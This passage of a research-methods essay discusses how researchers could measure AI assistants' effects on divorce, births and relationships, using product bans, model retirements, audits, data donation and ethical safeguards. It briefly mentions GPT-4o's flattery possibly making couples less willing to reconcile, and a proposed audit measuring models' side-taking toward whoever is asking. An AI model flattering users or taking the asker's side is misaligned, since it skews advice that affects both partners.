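Companies can also release a feature in some countries before others. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used Australia as a comparison when a petition website introduced an AI writing tool in the United States, Britain and Canada. The tool changed how people wrote their petitions but not how well they did. AI assistants might change how people write to their spouses without changing how many divorce.

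### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Researchers can study sudden bans and product changes without paying for an experiment, but people aren't randomly assigned to them. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on April 1, 2023, and lifted the ban late that month. People in neighbouring countries kept access, so they could serve as a comparison group.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that software releases by Italian programmers affiliated with an organisation fell by about 50% for two working days and then recovered. Broader measures of output did not change significantly.

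Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, a study of over 36,000 programmers that reached nearly the opposite result. Less experienced Italians became about 10% more likely to produce any output in the first two working days of the ban, while experienced ones hardly changed, apart from a small drop in routine tasks. If the estimated effect on programming, which is well recorded, can change this much, a single study of the ban's effect on family life would deserve little trust.

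The ban was also easy to get around. Italians searched more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, and rival chatbots stayed available. *Beyond Code* (2025) explains that people who get around a ban still count as banned in such a comparison, which makes the estimated effect too small.

Birth counts could not have revealed much about the effect of Italy's one-month ban on ChatGPT in April 2023. Italy had about 380,000 births that year, or 32,000 a month, and chance alone typically moves a monthly count of that size by about 180. Even if a tenth of Italians had been asking ChatGPT whether to have a child, and this had changed births among them by 5%, a month's ban would have changed births by only about 160, less than the chance variation. Far fewer people were using it that way at the time, and couples could have waited until May to ask. Outages last hours, so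 they are useful only for studying immediate reactions, such as whether people send more messages to friends that evening.

### Lost companions

In February 2023 the same Italian authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because minors could access sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic role play for users everywhere. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60.

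The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after the removal. It had fallen by one point over the same weeks of 2022, and it fell by four points around another Replika update in June 2023, so the removal very likely caused the anger and grief. In late March, the company let users who had joined before February return to the old version.

One way to study AI's influence on marriage would be to check whether people who lost an AI romantic partner started looking for a human one. Nobody seems to have done this. A dating service could count new sign-ups among people who belonged to Replika communities, though it would first have to identify them.

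Researchers could also measure AI's influence by studying the two times OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. According to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), OpenAI first removed the model in August 2025, restored it after protests, and retired it on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that 402 of 1,482 posts about the first removal (27%) expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found attachment in 38% of English posts and 78% of Japanese posts from the first 48 hours after that removal. These percentages describe people upset enough to post, and they depend on what each study counted as attachment.

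The retirement of GPT-4o in February 2026 left its users with a different model rather than none, so researchers could use it to test whether a model's manner affects relationships. If GPT-4o's flattery made couples less willing to make up, separations among its most devoted users should have fallen after the retirement, relative to those among people who had already switched. But the two groups probably differed in many other ways, and the retirement came the day before Valentine's Day, which may itself have affected separations.

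Character.AI's limits on minors allow a neater comparison. Since November 25, 2025, users under 18 have been unable to have open-ended conversations with its characters. People aged 17 and a half are much like people aged 18 and a half, so comparing how their social lives changed could show the effect of losing access. However, *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes the company's age checks as weak, and anyone can sign up with a false age. Few people marry or have children at 17, so such a study could look at friendships and dating but not births.

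*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) combined 19 such events, using 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments. In an average event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose immediately by about 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by about 12%, though the second increase could be due to chance. Suicidal expression and loneliness increased more when a change took away something that had sustained the relationship. The study probably overstates the effect of a typical change, because it included most kinds of event only if users had visibly complained. It also covers only the first 14 days after each event, and distressed users may simply have posted more than usual.

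China's rules on AI companions, in force since July 2026, may eventually provide better evidence because some apps responded by withdrawing their companions while others kept them. Researchers could compare the users of these two groups of apps. However, *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of discussions on the social network RedNote, found that some users moved their companions to other services or rebuilt them, so people whose app withdrew its companions did not always go without one.

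Studies of ChatGPT's original launch are weaker than any of these, because ChatGPT reached most countries at once. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compares forums whose questions a chatbot can answer with forums where people want human support. Trends in the two kinds of forum were already diverging before the launch, at rates close to the effects under study. Jaeger and colleagues found the same failure of parallel trends in the dispute over MTV's series.

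### Earlier signs of a change

Births and divorces are rare and take a long time to observe, so researchers will be tempted to measure something that changes sooner, such as whether people intend to have a child. If half of the women in a study intend to, the study needs only about 4,400 women per group to detect a 6% relative change in that share (for example, from 50% to 53%), which is a tenth of the number needed for births.

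Intentions to have a child predict births. In Galasso's survey, women who said in 2011 that they intended to have a child within three years went on to have about 0.36 more children by 2017 than other women of similar age, education and family situation, a big difference given that the average for all the women was 0.29. But his figures imply that the women who intended to have a child had only about 0.4 children each on average, so most of them had none by 2017.

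Stated intentions can predict births well and still be a poor measure of influence on births. The Pope's visit to Brazil changed women's stated intentions far more than it changed births. Galasso's message about day care, if its effect was real, raised births without changing intentions.

Attendance at couples counselling is an unclear sign that a couple will separate, since some couples go because they are about to part and others because they want to stay together. An assistant that recommends counselling could therefore raise attendance while lowering divorces. Moving out is a much clearer sign, although some people move back. Tracking it also covers the break-ups of unmarried couples, which divorce records leave out, and countries with good address registers can do this without a survey.

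A divorce filing is the early sign closest to the final event, but some couples withdraw it. An assistant that explains the forms could also lead couples to file sooner without changing how many divorce. Measuring filings and moves together would be reasonable. For births, the only early sign as good is pregnancy.

### A standing audit

Researchers can study the advice itself at any time without recruiting participants. Existing audits have mostly tested a few models once. A standing audit would put the same dilemmas to every major model at release and after each update, in several languages and from each partner's side.

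Suppose Sara wants a second child and Tom doesn't. The auditors write the same facts once as Sara would tell them and once as Tom would, and score each answer from 0 (firmly against having the child) to 100 (firmly for it). If Sara's version gets 80 and Tom's gets 40, then

lean = (80 + 40) / 2 − 50 = 10 points towards having the child

side-taking = (80 − 40) / 2 = 20 points towards whoever is asking

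If the next model scores 70 and 30, the lean has disappeared but the side-taking is as strong as before. Testing only Sara's version would not distinguish the lean from the side-taking. The midpoint isn't necessarily the right answer, because good advice depends on the couple's ages and money, so a change between two models is more informative than any single score.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) is a precedent for comparing generations of models. It tested OpenAI's models after users complained that GPT-4o's successors were "cold" and "robotic".

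Auditors would have to work quickly and use the same product as the public. Wu notes that OpenAI removed the latest version of GPT-4o from its developer service in February 2026 and kept only a fixed copy from November 2024. Since September 2025, ChatGPT has also been able to switch to another model in the middle of an emotional conversation. An audit through the developer service could therefore miss the answers ChatGPT gives to people who are upset.

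Audits of a model's answers could help other researchers decide when to look for effects. For example, if an update made the answers more favourable to having children in French but not in German, researchers could compare births among French and German speakers in Switzerland, provided that births in the two groups had followed parallel trends before the update. Audits cannot show who asks for advice, what they leave out of their questions, whether they follow the advice, or what they would have done without it.

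### Getting the data

In an encouragement design, researchers invite a randomly chosen group of people to use conversational AI. They give a statistics office a list of who was invited, and the office returns the number of births and divorces in each group, so the comparison doesn't require chat records. Researchers would need those records to find out which conversations mattered, and nobody has a general right to see them.

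In 2026, the simplest legal way for researchers to get chat histories is to ask users to donate them. European data protection law lets people obtain a copy of their personal data, which they can then give to researchers. ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan have already donated their histories. China's new rules also contain requirements on copying data, according to Yuan and colleagues. But donation is voluntary, and people in the middle of a divorce may be the least willing to take part.

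The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines, and the detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. An assistant is covered only if the European Commission has designated it, or its search function, as one of these services. The research must also concern risks to society as the law defines them. Those include serious harm to mental well-being, but the law doesn't mention births or divorces, so an applicant studying them would have to argue that they are connected to one of the defined risks.

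The United States has no comparable law for researchers. The Federal Trade Commission can demand information from companies, as it did from seven providers of companion chatbots in September 2025, but the companies send it to the agency rather than to researchers. Data on births, marriages and divorces are also harder to get, because the states keep the records and the national divorce figures leave out several states, including California.

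Researchers can use browsing panels without relying on AI companies for data. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) compared 945 households that had used ChatGPT with 429 that had used only Gemini, before and after a change to ChatGPT's search feature. Such a panel could show that someone visited an assistant the night before contacting a divorce lawyer, but it wouldn't usually show what they talked about.

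### Consent and ethics

A woman can agree to share her conversations with a chatbot, but they may include her husband's messages or mention his depression or affair, and he hasn't agreed to share any of that. Deleting everything about him would protect him, but researchers could then no longer judge whether the chatbot's advice was fair. A better compromise is for software on her phone or inside the AI company to read the conversation and give researchers only a label, such as "asked about leaving". Even labels need protection, because in a village with only one divorce that year, people could work out whose label it was.

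Experiments on such decisions raise a harder problem, because a participant who divorces cannot undo it by withdrawing her data. In their British trial, Luettgau and colleagues did not vary how serious people's problems or the advised steps were, and wrote that doing so would be "ethically very challenging". Google DeepMind had an internal ethics board approve its trial, told all participants afterwards what it had been testing, and let them have their data deleted. The model also needed supervision. In a pilot with 119 people, it sometimes made conversations more emotional, and Akbulut and colleagues changed its instructions before the main trial.

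Companies already change the advice their AI gives to all users at once, with no comparison group. They can argue that if they gave a new version to only half of users first, they would expose fewer people to it and learn more. This argument doesn't justify pushing randomly chosen couples to divorce or have a baby, but it is persuasive when a good counsellor might have given either answer, people have agreed to take part, and the experiment excludes anyone who mentions violence.

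Studies that take companion chatbots away from people need just as much care, because users were distressed after earlier withdrawals. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), some users supported limits for younger people but thought sudden, total bans would harm those who relied on the chatbots for comfort. Researchers could instead pay willing adults to take a break, warn them in advance, and let them return whenever they liked. This would make the effect harder to detect, since the people most attached to their companions would be the first to refuse or go back.
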